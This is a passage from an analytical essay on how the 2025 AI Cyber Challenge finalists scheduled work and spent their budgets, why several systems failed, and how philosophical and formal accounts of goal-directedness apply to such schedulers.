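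RoboDuck is harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues describe its design as the most agentic in the final, while Trail of Bits says its agents followed workflows that kept them on task. Both descriptions fit, because they apply to different decisions. An agent could choose which code to inspect and which input to try within a job, but ordinary code moved each suspected bug from one step to the next. A model's confidence influenced which suspected bugs advanced, but the designers chose the cutoff and the order of the steps.

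*FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer defensive system, a successor to FuzzingBrain, that gives a model more influence over the order of work. The system first maps which functions each fuzzer can reach. Each worker receives one combination of fuzzer and sanitizer and looks only at reachable functions, which should prevent much of the waste from the exhibition round. A powerful reasoning model then divides the code into at most five areas, such as the part of an image library that reads the sections of a file. It names the most important functions in each area and rates the area's risk.

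Fixed code, not the model, schedules the functions. It sorts them into a core group and a general group, then sets their priority according to the group and whether any worker has already analysed them. This stops several workers from examining the same important function in quick succession while other functions wait. V2 also chooses models by role. The most expensive models plan, mid-priced ones analyse code, and the cheapest ones shorten text and remove duplicate reports. Unlike Lacrosse's patcher, V2 can use an expensive model without waiting for a cheap one to fail.

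V2 found 36 of the 40 vulnerabilities that the organisers planted in C projects for the 2025 final. This result is weak evidence about the scheduling, because V2 also had newer models and a different way of describing suspected bugs. It ran after the contest, when its builders already knew what kinds of targets to expect.

AWE, a system that tests websites for vulnerabilities, divides the work similarly (Jaswal and Baghel, 2026). A language model turns initial information about a site into a ranked plan, which the orchestrator uses to select a few specialised agents. The paper calls the model's role advisory. The orchestrator tracks tokens, running time and the cost of tools, and can give less work to agents that are producing little or end the test early after an important finding. FuzzingBrain lacked this feedback in its exhibition round, where repeated failure led only to more attempts.

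Jaswal and Baghel compare AWE with MAPTA, an earlier system in which a language model coordinates the other agents. On a benchmark of 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications, AWE solved 54 in an average time of 53 seconds, and MAPTA solved 80 in an average of 191 seconds. If these averages include the failed attempts, AWE solved about 35 applications per hour of running time and MAPTA about 15. But MAPTA solved 26 more applications in total, so the better choice depends on whether time or coverage matters more.

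The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of putting a model in charge. MAPTA used GPT-5, while AWE used the less powerful Claude Sonnet 4. AWE also specialises in certain kinds of vulnerability, and its builders designed the comparison. The comparison does show that an advisory model and specialised agents can save time, at least on tasks that suit those agents.

The security company Zellic proposed giving a model even broader control. Zellic won $1 million from DARPA in the small-business track of the AI Cyber Challenge, but its system was not among the seven finalists. In the proposal, a root agent receives a general goal, such as finding and fixing bugs, and starts other agents to pursue different lines of investigation. These agents can divide their goals further and start their own agents, with different models, tools or resource limits. Zellic built a prototype of the planning system,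 but its description includes no rule for dividing a budget among the agents and no results on how well the root agent chose.

A root agent's own decisions would also cost money. If it makes a $0.10 call before each of 1,000 jobs, scheduling alone costs $100. FuzzingBrain V2 avoids most of this cost by asking the expensive model for a plan and letting ordinary code apply it to many functions. But the plan can go out of date, whereas a root agent could reconsider after every result.

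The two arrangements would also respond differently to a new scoring rule. If a patch were worth 1 point instead of 6, Buttercup would follow the same steps until a programmer changed them. A root agent with the new rule in its prompt could move its budget from patching to proofs without any change to the code. Zellic's description doesn't include a test of this.

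## What spending, failures and scores show

The seven finalists of 2025 had the same budgets, targets and scoring rule, but each divided its resources differently. The final was still a poor test of scheduling, because several systems stopped working partway through, and a system that isn't running scores no points however well it ranks its jobs.

The fullest analysis is by Zhang and colleagues, who had the organisers' database of scores and logs and the code of all seven systems. Many of these researchers belonged to Team Atlanta, which won. Others had worked on FuzzingBrain or Lacrosse, or for one of the organisers, Kudu Dynamics. None lists Trail of Bits or Theori as an affiliation, so their account of what went wrong in Buttercup and RoboDuck comes from outside those teams. Their main conclusion, that reliability explains most of the gap in scores, reflects well on Team Atlanta, which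 had made robustness its first priority. But the organisers assigned the scores, and the teams reviewed the relevant passages before the researchers submitted the paper.

### Spending and rank

Trail of Bits (2025) published what each team spent. The last column shows the score divided by total spending. Lacrosse's total is the sum of its two parts, about $500 more than the total Trail of Bits reported.

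| System | Score | Cloud | Models | Total | Points per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 392.8 | $73,900 | $29,400 | $103,300 | 3.8 |
| Buttercup | 219.4 | $18,500 | $21,100 | $39,600 | 5.5 |
| RoboDuck | 210.7 | $20,300 | $11,500 | $31,800 | 6.6 |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | $63,200 | $12,200 | $75,400 | 2.0 |
| Artiphishell | 135.9 | $54,900 | $2,900 | $57,800 | 2.4 |
| BugBuster | 105.0 | $38,700 | $1,100 | $39,800 | 2.6 |
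| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,100 | $600 | $7,700 | 1.2 |

No team used up its cloud budget or its model credits. Atlantis came closest, spending 87 per cent of its cloud budget and 59 per cent of its credits, though its designers had aimed to use both in full. Five of the seven teams spent less than a quarter of their credits.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average when they are unrelated:

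rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Ranking the seven teams by model spending gives the same order as ranking them by score, except that RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain swap places. The Spearman rank correlation with score is about 0.96 for model spending, 0.43 for cloud spending and 0.46 for total spending.

The match with model spending is unlikely to be a coincidence. Seven teams can finish in 5,040 different orders, and only seven of them match the ranking by model spending at least this closely. The correlations for cloud and total spending could easily be due to chance, and small changes in the data alter them. If Trail of Bits had spent another $300, Buttercup would have overtaken BugBuster in total spending and the correlation would have been 0.61. Without Lacrosse, which came last on every measure, the correlation for cloud spending drops to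 0.09, while the one for model spending is still 0.94.

### Why more credits might not have bought more points

The lower-placed teams would not necessarily have done better by making more model calls, because a system that breaks eventually stops both spending money and scoring points. Suppose two identical systems each spend $200 an hour and earn 2 points an hour. One fails after 50 hours and the other runs for 140. The second spends $18,000 more and scores 180 more points, though a larger budget would not have helped either system.

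In the final, Atlantis scored in all seven phases, Buttercup's score levelled off after the third and RoboDuck's after the fourth, and Lacrosse was largely inactive after the early phases. Comparing points and spending per hour of normal running would be fairer, but these rates are difficult to calculate because the teams chose which records to send to the organisers and because a faulty system can keep spending. RoboDuck's records, for example, include model activity on projects from the first phase while the third was under way.

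BugBuster also complicates the link between model spending and success. It spent $1,100 on models but earned 70.1 points for proofs of vulnerability, second only to Atlantis with 79.6. It finished sixth because it earned 14.2 points for patches, and the team blames a bug in its submission code for most of the lost points. When teams are ranked by proof points alone, the correlation with model spending is 0.54, compared with 0.89 for patch points. The difference makes some sense, since a fuzzer can find a crash without a model but all seven systems used models to write patches. However, BugBuster's bug, which was unrelated to its spending, also contributes to the difference.

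Buttercup took second place ahead of RoboDuck because its submissions were more accurate. Before penalties, RoboDuck had about 227 points and Buttercup about 220. RoboDuck then lost 16.3 points, mostly because of bursts of invalid submissions on a few projects, while Buttercup lost 0.6. Fewer than a third of RoboDuck's patches were accurate. A better rule for holding back doubtful patches might have helped Theori more than another $10,000 of credits.

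Ranking the systems by score per dollar changes the order, putting RoboDuck first, Buttercup second and Atlantis third. FuzzingBrain drops from fourth to sixth because it rented so many machines. This ranking is useful to someone who wants to run these systems on a small budget, but the contest didn't reward low spending. A system that spent $1,000, earned 10 points and stopped would rank first on efficiency but just ahead of Lacrosse on points.

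Efficiency on a small workload is also weak evidence of how a system will perform on a large one. According to Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*, Buttercup was the best system in the first exhibition round, using about $1,000 of the $30,000 available, but "crashed hard" in the second.

DARPA gave an average cost of about $152 for each successful proof, patch, static-analysis verdict or link. The teams spent $359,000, which implies roughly 2,360 successes. The seven systems together found only 54 known vulnerabilities in the final and patched 43, so the total presumably includes duplicates. Lacrosse, the system with the lowest score, submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single vulnerability. If DARPA counted them all, Lacrosse lowered the average cost more than any other system did.

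### What broke

The evidence is best for Lacrosse, whose own post-mortem confirms that the master scheduler's machine ran out of memory, though Zhang and colleagues do not report what filled it. The failure stopped the whole system because its design was centralized. In *Two-year Recap*, BugBuster team member lkmidas, citing an interview with the Lacrosse team, says its workers communicated only with the central node. This account is second-hand, but it fits the outcome. Lacrosse's 9.6 points are what one proof, one patch and the bonus for linking them would earn.

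Team Shellphish's post-mortem lists several faults in Artiphishell, including an incorrect setting for its model budget. The system spent only 6 per cent of its credits. Before the results, Trail of Bits had said that a sizable part of Artiphishell's model budget went to Grammar Guy, a component in which a model writes and refines descriptions of a target's input format for the fuzzer. Such low spending would be strange for that design unless something was limiting it. The team's admission is good evidence that the mistake happened, but not of how many points the team lost, because nobody knows what the system would have found with the missing model calls.

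BugBuster's loss is easier to estimate. Among the other six systems, Artiphishell had the lowest ratio of patch points to proof points, at 1.14. At that ratio, BugBuster would have earned about 80 patch points instead of 14 and finished fourth, even without extra bonuses for linking, assuming its patches were as good as Artiphishell's. Its submission code was also new. Writing about 12 hours before the results, lkmidas recalls that the team added two components very close to the deadline, after the organisers had settled the rules on duplicates. These components removed duplicate patches and submitted the rest, and lkmidas says testing them was a nightmare.

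The explanation for Buttercup and RoboDuck is weaker. Zhang and colleagues had no post-mortem from either team, but their most likely hypothesis is that both had trouble with a third-phase Wireshark project whose compiled files needed about 1 terabyte of disk space. A single build takes 20.9 gigabytes, so the total presumably includes a separate copy for each of the 47 harnesses. A system that fills its disks can fail on every other project too. The timing fits Buttercup well. RoboDuck kept scoring for another phase, but its activity on old projects suggests that it wasn't cleaning up after finished work, which would have made a shortage of space worse.

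Atlantis, the winning system, did no visible work on the Java projects based on poi, a library for reading Microsoft Office files. It sent only periodic signals that it was still running. Those projects had seven planted vulnerabilities, so Atlantis lost up to 14 points for proofs. The fault probably didn't reduce its score for patches, since no other team patched any of the seven.

The Wireshark patch that Atlantis lost to its 30-minute limit is the clearest case of a scheduling rule lowering a score. The project took 459 seconds to build on the researchers' 128-core machine, but Atlantis ran its patching agents on 32-core machines. If a quarter of the cores meant four times the build time, one build would take just over 30 minutes. Real builds don't scale in exact proportion to cores, so the true figure was probably lower, but it clearly left little time to write and test a patch.

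Eight other vulnerabilities went unpatched in the final, although a standard patching agent could fix them in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the causes were missing proofs, general instability and too many proofs waiting for a patch at once. Only the last is a scheduling problem, and they do not say how many of the eight it accounts for.

### What ordinary fuzzers could find

To see how much the finalists' special techniques added, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the contest's targets. They gave each harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours, let fuzzers on the same harness share useful inputs, and did three runs. The runs took 8,906 CPU-hours in total and found 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities. The finalists together found another 22, and nobody found the remaining seven.

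The whole experiment used about half the computing that Atlantis's plan allotted to a single project. At the price implied by that plan, about 7 cents per core-hour, the experiment would have cost a little over $600.

That comparison favors the fuzzers. A full session of six hours on 16 cores takes 96 CPU-hours, so the total covers only about 93 full sessions across all three runs, while the contest's projects had 301 harnesses. The researchers must have stopped many sessions early or left many harnesses out. If they left out harnesses that led to no planted bug, they made the most valuable scheduling decision before the experiment began, using information that no finalist had.

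The organisers also meant some targets to be easy to crash. They filled shadowsocks-libev and one other project mostly with bugs a fuzzer could find, because they wanted to test how well systems patched bugs and removed duplicates. Projects like these appeared from the third phase onwards, when some systems were already failing.

Zhang and colleagues argue from these results that standard techniques could have placed in the top three if they had run reliably for the whole contest. The third-place team scored 210.7 points. A rough estimate of what reaching that score would require assumes that the system submitted all 34 proofs, linked every correct patch to its proof, and lost nothing for accuracy. Before the time factor, each proof earns 2 points and each correct patch adds 10, including the bonus for the link.

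| Average time factor | Points from 34 proofs | Points added per patch | Patches needed for third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 61.2 | 9.0 | 17 |
| 0.75 | 51.0 | 7.5 | 22 |

In the researchers' patching experiment, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, one of Atlantis's patching agents, correctly fixed 36 of the 63 vulnerabilities between them. At the same rate, they would fix about 19 of the 34 that the fuzzers found. The system would then score about 232 points and come second if its average time factor were 0.9, or score about 194 and come fourth if it were 0.75.

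So the claim is plausible, but it depends on speed, and the assumptions are generous. A system in the contest would have had to choose its harnesses without knowing where the bugs were. It would also have submitted some wrong patches that pass every automatic check, each of which would have lowered its accuracy multiplier. Ordinary techniques would have needed only 210.7 points to reach third place, partly because some of the seven systems had broken down.

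daniel.haxx.se's *AIxCC curl details* (2025) provides some independent support for the view that the bugs were easy. In it, curl's lead developer judges the bugs planted in his project to be rather straightforward, though he hadn't looked much at the other projects. He suspects the real difficulty was picking them out from everything else the tools reported. Another tool had recently given the curl developers more than 600 potential issues.

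But a bug that an expert can easily see in the source code can be hard for a machine to trigger. The ordinary fuzzers missed at least four of the six curl bugs. No finalist found two of those four either, which were behind cryptographic transformations of the input. Of the 22 vulnerabilities that only the finalists found, 15 were in projects that focused on a code change, where a model could read the change and write an input to target it. Standard techniques might have been enough for third place, but they would have missed a large share of the bugs.

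### Staying up and choosing well

A scheduler has to keep running and pick useful jobs. Lacrosse failed to keep running, and once its master node was gone, even a perfect ranking of its jobs would have made no difference. In the exhibition round that Sheng and colleagues describe, FuzzingBrain's workers ran steadily, but on useless jobs.

Many bugs that ordinary fuzzers found and the finalists missed fall outside both categories. One systemd bug crashes the program only the second time the input runs. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but systems that ran it once discarded valid proofs. In libavif, an unusual build setup broke some systems before they could start fuzzing. Even a scheduler that assigned every job well could have scored nothing on these bugs. A missed bug in the video decoder dav1d was closer to a bad choice of work, because it needed a sanitizer for undefined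 behaviour, and only Buttercup handled it successfully.

In other cases the two kinds of failure are hard to separate, because starting too many useful jobs can stop all of them from finishing. If Wireshark did bring down Buttercup and RoboDuck, the immediate problem was a full disk, but a scheduler that treated disk space as a resource could have limited the number of builds kept at once. Mechanical Phish's scheduler refused to start jobs that would not fit in memory. BugBuster had a similar problem with models. lkmidas writes that its components hit the providers' rate limits in the second exhibition round, and the team had to think harder about how to divide model use among them and how many copies to run in parallel.

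A rule for choosing work can also disable part of a system. Hours before the deadline, Team Atlanta found that Atlantis would not patch any file with "fuzz" in its path. The rule was meant to exclude fuzzing harnesses, but the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the project names in a final test, so the rule could have matched every file. Atlantis earned 171 points for patches in the final, and nearly all of its 136 points for linking also depended on patches. The team later found that no project name in the scored round would have triggered the bug.

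BugBuster is the best available test of the idea that reliability was what mattered. Xinyu Xing, the team's mentor, had argued above all for testing and stability, and for methods the team already knew would work. The system reported activity throughout the 143-hour contest and relied mainly on conventional fuzzing. Its proof score supports the argument of Zhang and colleagues, since a reliable system built around standard methods beat five others at finding bugs. But it finished sixth because its last step, submitting patches, was faulty. Reliability therefore has to include submitting patches correctly as well as staying active.

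### The missing experiment

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system while keeping the rest the same, to measure what that part contributes. Zhang and colleagues did not run one on any finalist. For Atlantis, a simple ablation would compare the original system with a copy that gives each project a fixed share of the money and never returns unused funds to the pool. Both would need the same targets, models and machines, and several runs each, because results from fuzzers and language models vary between runs. Ten runs at Atlantis's spending in the final would cost more than $1 million.

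The existing logs can't replace this experiment. Team Shellphish could recalculate its score under other patching rules after the 2016 final because the patches already existed. But different scheduling choices would have led to jobs that never ran, and the logs can't show what those jobs would have found. The organisers also designed their data collection for monitoring and scoring during the contest, and Zhang and colleagues regret that it is less suited to explaining a system's behaviour afterwards.

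Without an ablation, nobody can say whether Atlantis's budget allocator helped it win, hurt its performance or had no effect. The same is true of the other six systems. The reference experiment doesn't answer this either, because it changed the techniques, the running conditions and possibly the choice of harnesses at once.

The answer may also depend on how scarce money is. All seven teams finished with money left, so their total budgets seldom forced them to choose between jobs, although rate limits, deadlines and limits on the number of machines sometimes did. Replacing the scheduler might therefore have made little difference. An ablation with a tenth of the budget would cost less and reveal more, because the system would have to turn down many jobs that the finalists could afford.

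## Whether a scheduler pursues a goal

An ablation would show how many points a scheduler adds to a system's score, but not whether the scheduler pursues those points. Faster disks would also add points, but no one would say they have a goal. Deciding whether a scheduler has one requires an account of what it means to pursue a goal. Philosophers and AI researchers have offered several, which lead to different conclusions about the schedulers in DARPA's two contests.

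### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses its physical makeup and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that it will work as designed, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires just means being reliably predictable in this way.

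Almost anything would pass a lax version of this test. In Dennett's example, we could explain why a lectern never moves by saying that it wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there. He rules the lectern out because this explanation predicts nothing that we didn't already know. But he allows that even the cleverest engineers may be unable to think clearly about a time-sharing system without talking about what it wants and believes. Such a system divides one computer among many users, so a scheduler is central to it.

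A scheduler that gives every harness 20 minutes in turn is close to Dennett's lectern, because saying that it wants every harness to have 20 minutes adds nothing. Meister, the priority-based scheduler of 2016, is a harder case. An opponent who had never seen its code could assume that it wanted to win and correctly predict that it would drop work on programs DARPA had withdrawn. But anyone who had read the code would do better with the design stance, predicting that Meister would start the highest-ranked jobs until the cluster was full.

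*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds what it calls a unity condition. Explaining behaviour by a goal is worthwhile when the goal unites a range of behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal looks for food in many ways, depending on what it senses, and probably no single chemical process produces exactly those actions. Meister seems to fail this condition, because one mechanism, sorting a list and starting the jobs at the top, explains everything it does.

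Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two kinds of description of the same behaviour. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent description names a goal and derives the outputs as a roughly optimal way of reaching it. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

probability of an agent = A / (A + D)

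Here A is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions taken together, and D is the same probability under the device descriptions.

They tried this on an object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent description had one balloon as its goal and allowed for some mistakes. The device descriptions could use only the object's last move and whatever was directly in front of it. When the object went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions made its path about 940 times as probable as the device descriptions did. When it simply turned at every wall, the device descriptions made its path much more probable, although an onlooker might have said that it wanted to avoid walls. An object that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent. By this test, a scheduler that is bad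 at earning points could still count as pursuing them.

Whether a system counts as pursuing a goal depends on the observer's background knowledge and on which descriptions of the system are short. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when the room is colder than the setting" is about as simple as "keep the room near the setting". The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, only reacts to the current position, but a mechanical description of it is a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. A full mechanical description of Meister would have to include all the rules that set priorities, but it would probably still be better than describing Meister as an agent, because assuming that its goal is to score points would lead to wrong predictions of many of its choices.

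### Goals as adaptation

Both of these approaches judge a system by what it actually does. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this can't separate a goal from a coincidence. A rock of exactly the right size can block a pipe, but it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy, or its rule for what to do in each situation, if its actions had different effects.

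Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

The experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four. Choosing right would then succeed only 30 per cent of the time, and a mouse that had learned about the change from repeated trials would choose left. That mouse is an agent because its policy depends on what its actions lead to.

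The same kind of experiment separates ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means. A system keeps adapting to a final objective even after the experimenter has cut off all of that objective's effects.

By this test, BandFuzz, the scheduler that learns which fuzzers reach new code, is an agent whose final objective is coverage. Its choices don't depend on bugs or points, so it would still move processor time to whichever fuzzer was reaching the most new code even if that code never contained any bugs.

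A simple thermostat fails the test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on whenever the room was cold. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same of most policies trained by reinforcement learning, which stop adapting when training ends.

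The test requires the modeller to label some variables as mechanisms, which set how the other variables depend on one another. This is a weakness because the result can depend on the labels. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the same mouse counts as an agent in a model with such labels and not in one without them. For schedulers, the label determines whether the same response to a new scoring rule counts as a change of policy. It does if the rule is a fixed fact about the contest, but if the scheduler reads the rule from a file every minute, the response is an ordinary reaction to an input, under an unchanged policy.

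### Measuring a choice between two targets

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the labels by going back to prediction. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

One measure of goal-directedness compares a system's choices with a range of predictions. Each prediction is the most random behaviour that would achieve a given level of success, so the range runs from choosing purely by chance to always choosing the best option. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting prediction gives to the system's actual choices, minus the same average for random guessing.

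Suppose a scheduler repeatedly chooses between two targets, and evidence such as recent crashes shows which is better. If it chooses the better one a share p of the time, its score is

score = ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

| Better target chosen | Average log-probability, best prediction | Average log-probability, random guess | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
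| 90% | −0.325 | −0.693 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.693 | 0.69 |

A nat is a unit of information, and 0.69 nats equals one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. The score rises slowly at first. In the case that MacDermott and colleagues work through, choosing correctly 80 per cent of the time gives only 0.19 nats.

A fixed rule can also get the maximum. Take a rule that always picks the smaller target and ignores all the evidence.

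| Which target is better | Fixed rule chooses the better one | Score of fixed rule | Score of a scheduler that always follows the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the smaller | 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Each half the time | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always the larger | 0% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the first row, the fixed rule and the evidence-following scheduler make identical choices, so they cannot be distinguished by any measure of those choices. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a policy gets the maximum score if it is the only optimal one in the situations under study, whatever process produced it. In the last row, the fixed rule always picks the worse target and still scores 0.69, because behaviour that consistently defeats a goal is as predictable from that goal as behaviour that achieves it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance,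 which would change the fixed rule's score in that row to −0.69.

The middle row reveals the fixed rule only because the better target varies there. An observer has to change a scheduler's environment and measure again to find out whether it is like the rock or the mouse. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this as the main drawback of their measure, and suggest that applying it to deliberately altered situations, as in *Discovering Agents*, might fix it.

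Success is also weaker evidence of a goal when the goal is easy to reach. In one of their experiments, an optimal agent crossed a windy grid to a goal beside a cliff. As the goal grew from one square to three, the agent's goal-directedness score fell from 37.8 to 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9 with a fourth square. The same caution applies to the scores in the 2016 final, because a system could do well there by doing nothing. The maximum goal-directedness score also grows with the number of decisions and options, so a scheduler that makes ten choices should not be compared with one that makes a thousand.

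They also show that if a scheduler's choices affect points only through what results it submits and when, it must score at least as high for pursuing those submissions as for pursuing points. A high score for pursuing points therefore can't show that points are its final objective. If the observer treats the scheduler's own actions as its goal, every rule without randomness gets the maximum score, including a fixed time slice.

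### If patches earned nothing

Suppose patches stopped earning points during the run, while proofs of vulnerability still earned 2 points. Whether a scheduler would then move resources away from patching, without anyone rewriting its code, distinguishes the schedulers better than their scores do.

A fixed time slice would carry on as before, since it depends only on the clock. Meister would carry on too. It started and killed jobs as the game changed, but programmers had set its priorities in advance. In the earlier example with four jobs, the patch for program B would keep its priority of 80 and its place in the queue.

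The 2016 final came close to testing whether a scheduler pursues a goal. Patches were worth much less than Team Shellphish had assumed, but Mechanical Phish kept patching. Scriba, the component that chose what to submit, never compared the points lost by patching with the points saved.

BandFuzz learns from returns, which Meister did not, but only from coverage. A scheduler of the same type could learn from points instead. Imagine one that chooses between patching and fuzzing and counts a turn as a success if it earns anything. Starting from Beta(1,1) for both, it has had 12 successes in 20 turns of patching and 4 in 20 turns of fuzzing, so the means are 13/22 and 5/22. If patches stop paying, patching needs 36 failures in a row before its mean falls below that of fuzzing:

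13 / (22 + 36) = 0.224, and 5 / 22 = 0.227

If each turn takes 20 minutes, 36 failures take 12 hours, the entire window for a large project in the 2025 final. The scheduler would adapt without new code, but perhaps too late to matter. It also has no information about why the rewards stopped, so it would respond the same way if the patching component had broken and patches were still worth 6 points.

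A scheduler that represents the final objective could respond before losing anything. The earlier calculation of expected points gave 3.0 for a patch job and 0.10 for a fuzzing job, once fuzzing received credit for the patch it might open up. With patches worth nothing, the figures are

patch: 0.5 × 0 = 0

fuzzing: 0.02 × (2 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.04

Fuzzing now comes first. The greedy and discounted rules in CIRCA, a planner for simulated aircraft, also recalculated priorities from the value of each target.

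Someone still has to change the 6 to a 0, just as a programmer could have lowered Meister's numerical priorities, but the programmer has less to work out. In the calculation above, that one edit corrects the rank of every patch job and removes the credit that fuzzing received for later patches. With Meister, the programmer would have to work out what the new rule meant for each kind of job and adjust the numbers one by one. A system represents an objective, in the sense that matters here, when it derives its other priorities from that objective.

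A root agent like the one Zellic proposed could read the new rule in its prompt and make the adjustment itself. If nobody told it about the change, it would have to notice the missing points, as the learning scheduler would.

| Scheduler | What its choices depend on | If patches stop earning points |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed time slice | The clock | No change |
| Meister | Waiting jobs and preset priorities | No change |
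| BandFuzz | New code reached by each fuzzer | No change |
| Learning from points | Points earned so far | Moves away after many failures |
| Greedy rule using point values | Expected points | Moves away after one edit |
| Model-led, with the rule in its prompt | The model's reading of the rule and the results | Probably moves away once told |

The last row is a prediction, since nobody has published this experiment on a cyber reasoning system. A researcher could run it cheaply by giving the same root agent two prompts that differ only in the stated value of a patch, repeating each run several times, and comparing how the agent divides its budget.

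The closest evidence comes from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *R^3-Bench*, who gave language models six problems at once and one budget to share among them. The problems covered mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning, and each set had three easy, two medium and one hard. The budget was 20 or 80 per cent of what the model used without a limit. The researchers used separate runs on single problems to calculate how many each model could have solved with the best division of the budget. The models fell short of this number in 71 of 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and access to tools, and matched it in the other.

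The models also adapted poorly as they worked. Only one of the six, DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 50 per cent on a measure of how often a model changed strategy in response to both new evidence and the remaining budget. When budgets were very tight, the most common reason models missed a problem they could have solved was that they had used the whole budget on others. With looser budgets, they more often stopped after partial progress.

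These results are a reason to doubt that a model-led scheduler would spend its budget well. They are weak evidence about whether it would change its aims if the scoring rule changed, because every problem in the benchmark was worth one point throughout. A scheduler can respond to the right objective and still divide the money badly.

### Replacing one part at a time

The counterfactual changes the world but not the system. To compare the places where the goal might lie, it helps to replace one part of the system and keep everything else the same, including the world. The system's aims have changed if it then delivers a different kind of result or delivers it to someone else, but only its efficiency has changed if the amount is all that differs.

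| Part replaced | Substitute | Effect on aims | Effect on efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Equal shares for all jobs | None | Usually lower, occasionally higher |
| Submission rule | A rule that withholds every patch | Repairs no longer reach anyone | Patching effort goes to waste |
| Worker agents | Different models for the same tasks | None | Higher or lower |
| Designers' priorities | Finding bugs for attackers to use | New aims in most components | Depends on the new design |

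#### The scheduler

A cyber reasoning system that divided its compute budget into equal shares would still fuzz its targets, prove vulnerabilities and write patches. Atlantis worked somewhat like this when it divided its money evenly among projects.

Equal shares may not lower efficiency much. With the looser budget and no tools, Wang and colleagues found that giving each problem one sixth of the budget would have beaten the model's own choices for three of the six models. In a smaller test with tight budgets and tools, at least one simple fixed scheduler beat the model in six of nine combinations of model and subject, though none was best in every combination. The first comparison is biased towards equal shares because it counts a problem as solved if any earlier attempt succeeded within the budget, and the researchers made five attempts at every budget level. A model that solves a problem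 one time in five has a 67 per cent chance of at least one success in five attempts, but in the contest it had only one attempt.

The case for attributing a goal to the scheduler is stronger than this substitution suggests. Equal shares preserve the system's aims because every kind of work still gets some compute. A scheduler that gave patching no compute would turn the same system into a pure bug-finder, even with its patching agents intact. When finding and repairing bugs compete for the same processors, the scheduler alone determines how much of one the system gives up for more of the other. People's goals also show in what they give up when they can't have everything.

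This argument is strongest when resources are scarce, but money was rarely scarce in the 2025 final. The argument applies equally well to a scheduler with fixed priorities, which reflect a tradeoff its designers made beforehand.

#### The submission rule

A system could spend its whole budget on patches and repair nothing if its last component never sent them. In the 2016 replay, changing only Scriba's patching rule moved Mechanical Phish from third place to first. If the last component sent every proof of vulnerability to a criminal group instead of the organisers, a defensive system would become an offensive one, even though the scheduler and the workers would do exactly what they did before.

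The submission rule is also where many systems followed the scoring formula most closely, for example by holding back doubtful patches to protect their accuracy. If patches earned nothing and still counted as errors, the best rule would be to submit none.

But most of these rules wouldn't have detected that. Lacrosse, for example, would have submitted its unproven patches at the same fixed time even if they had been worthless. RoboDuck's rule was more adaptive because it accounted for the system's success with earlier patches. A submission rule can also only choose among results that already exist. Withholding patches doesn't stop other components from spending money on them, so the system as a whole would be working towards something it never delivered. The substitution shows that the submission rule controls who benefits from the work, but not that it directs the work.

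#### The worker agents

The language-model agents are the components that look most like agents in the sense of Kenton and colleagues. If a debugger command stops working, an agent writing a proof can read the error message and try another approach. Its choices depend on what its actions do, and they adapt within minutes. Meister could not adapt in this way even over ten hours.

They adapt towards local goals, though. An agent whose task is to crash a program pursues the crash, whether or not it is useful to the system. FuzzingBrain's workers, for example, kept trying to trigger a bug they could not reach. When FuzzingBrain switched to another company's model after a failed call, cost and quality could change, but the system kept looking for the same bugs.

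This result depends on choosing a substitute that does the same task. If the patching agents were replaced by agents that wrote documentation, the system would no longer repair anything, and its aims would have changed. The choice of substitute matters for the scheduler too, since equal shares left the system's aims unchanged but a share of zero for patching changed them. A substitution test can therefore show that a part can change a system's aims, but a substitution that leaves them unchanged doesn't prove that the part can't.

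#### The designers' priorities

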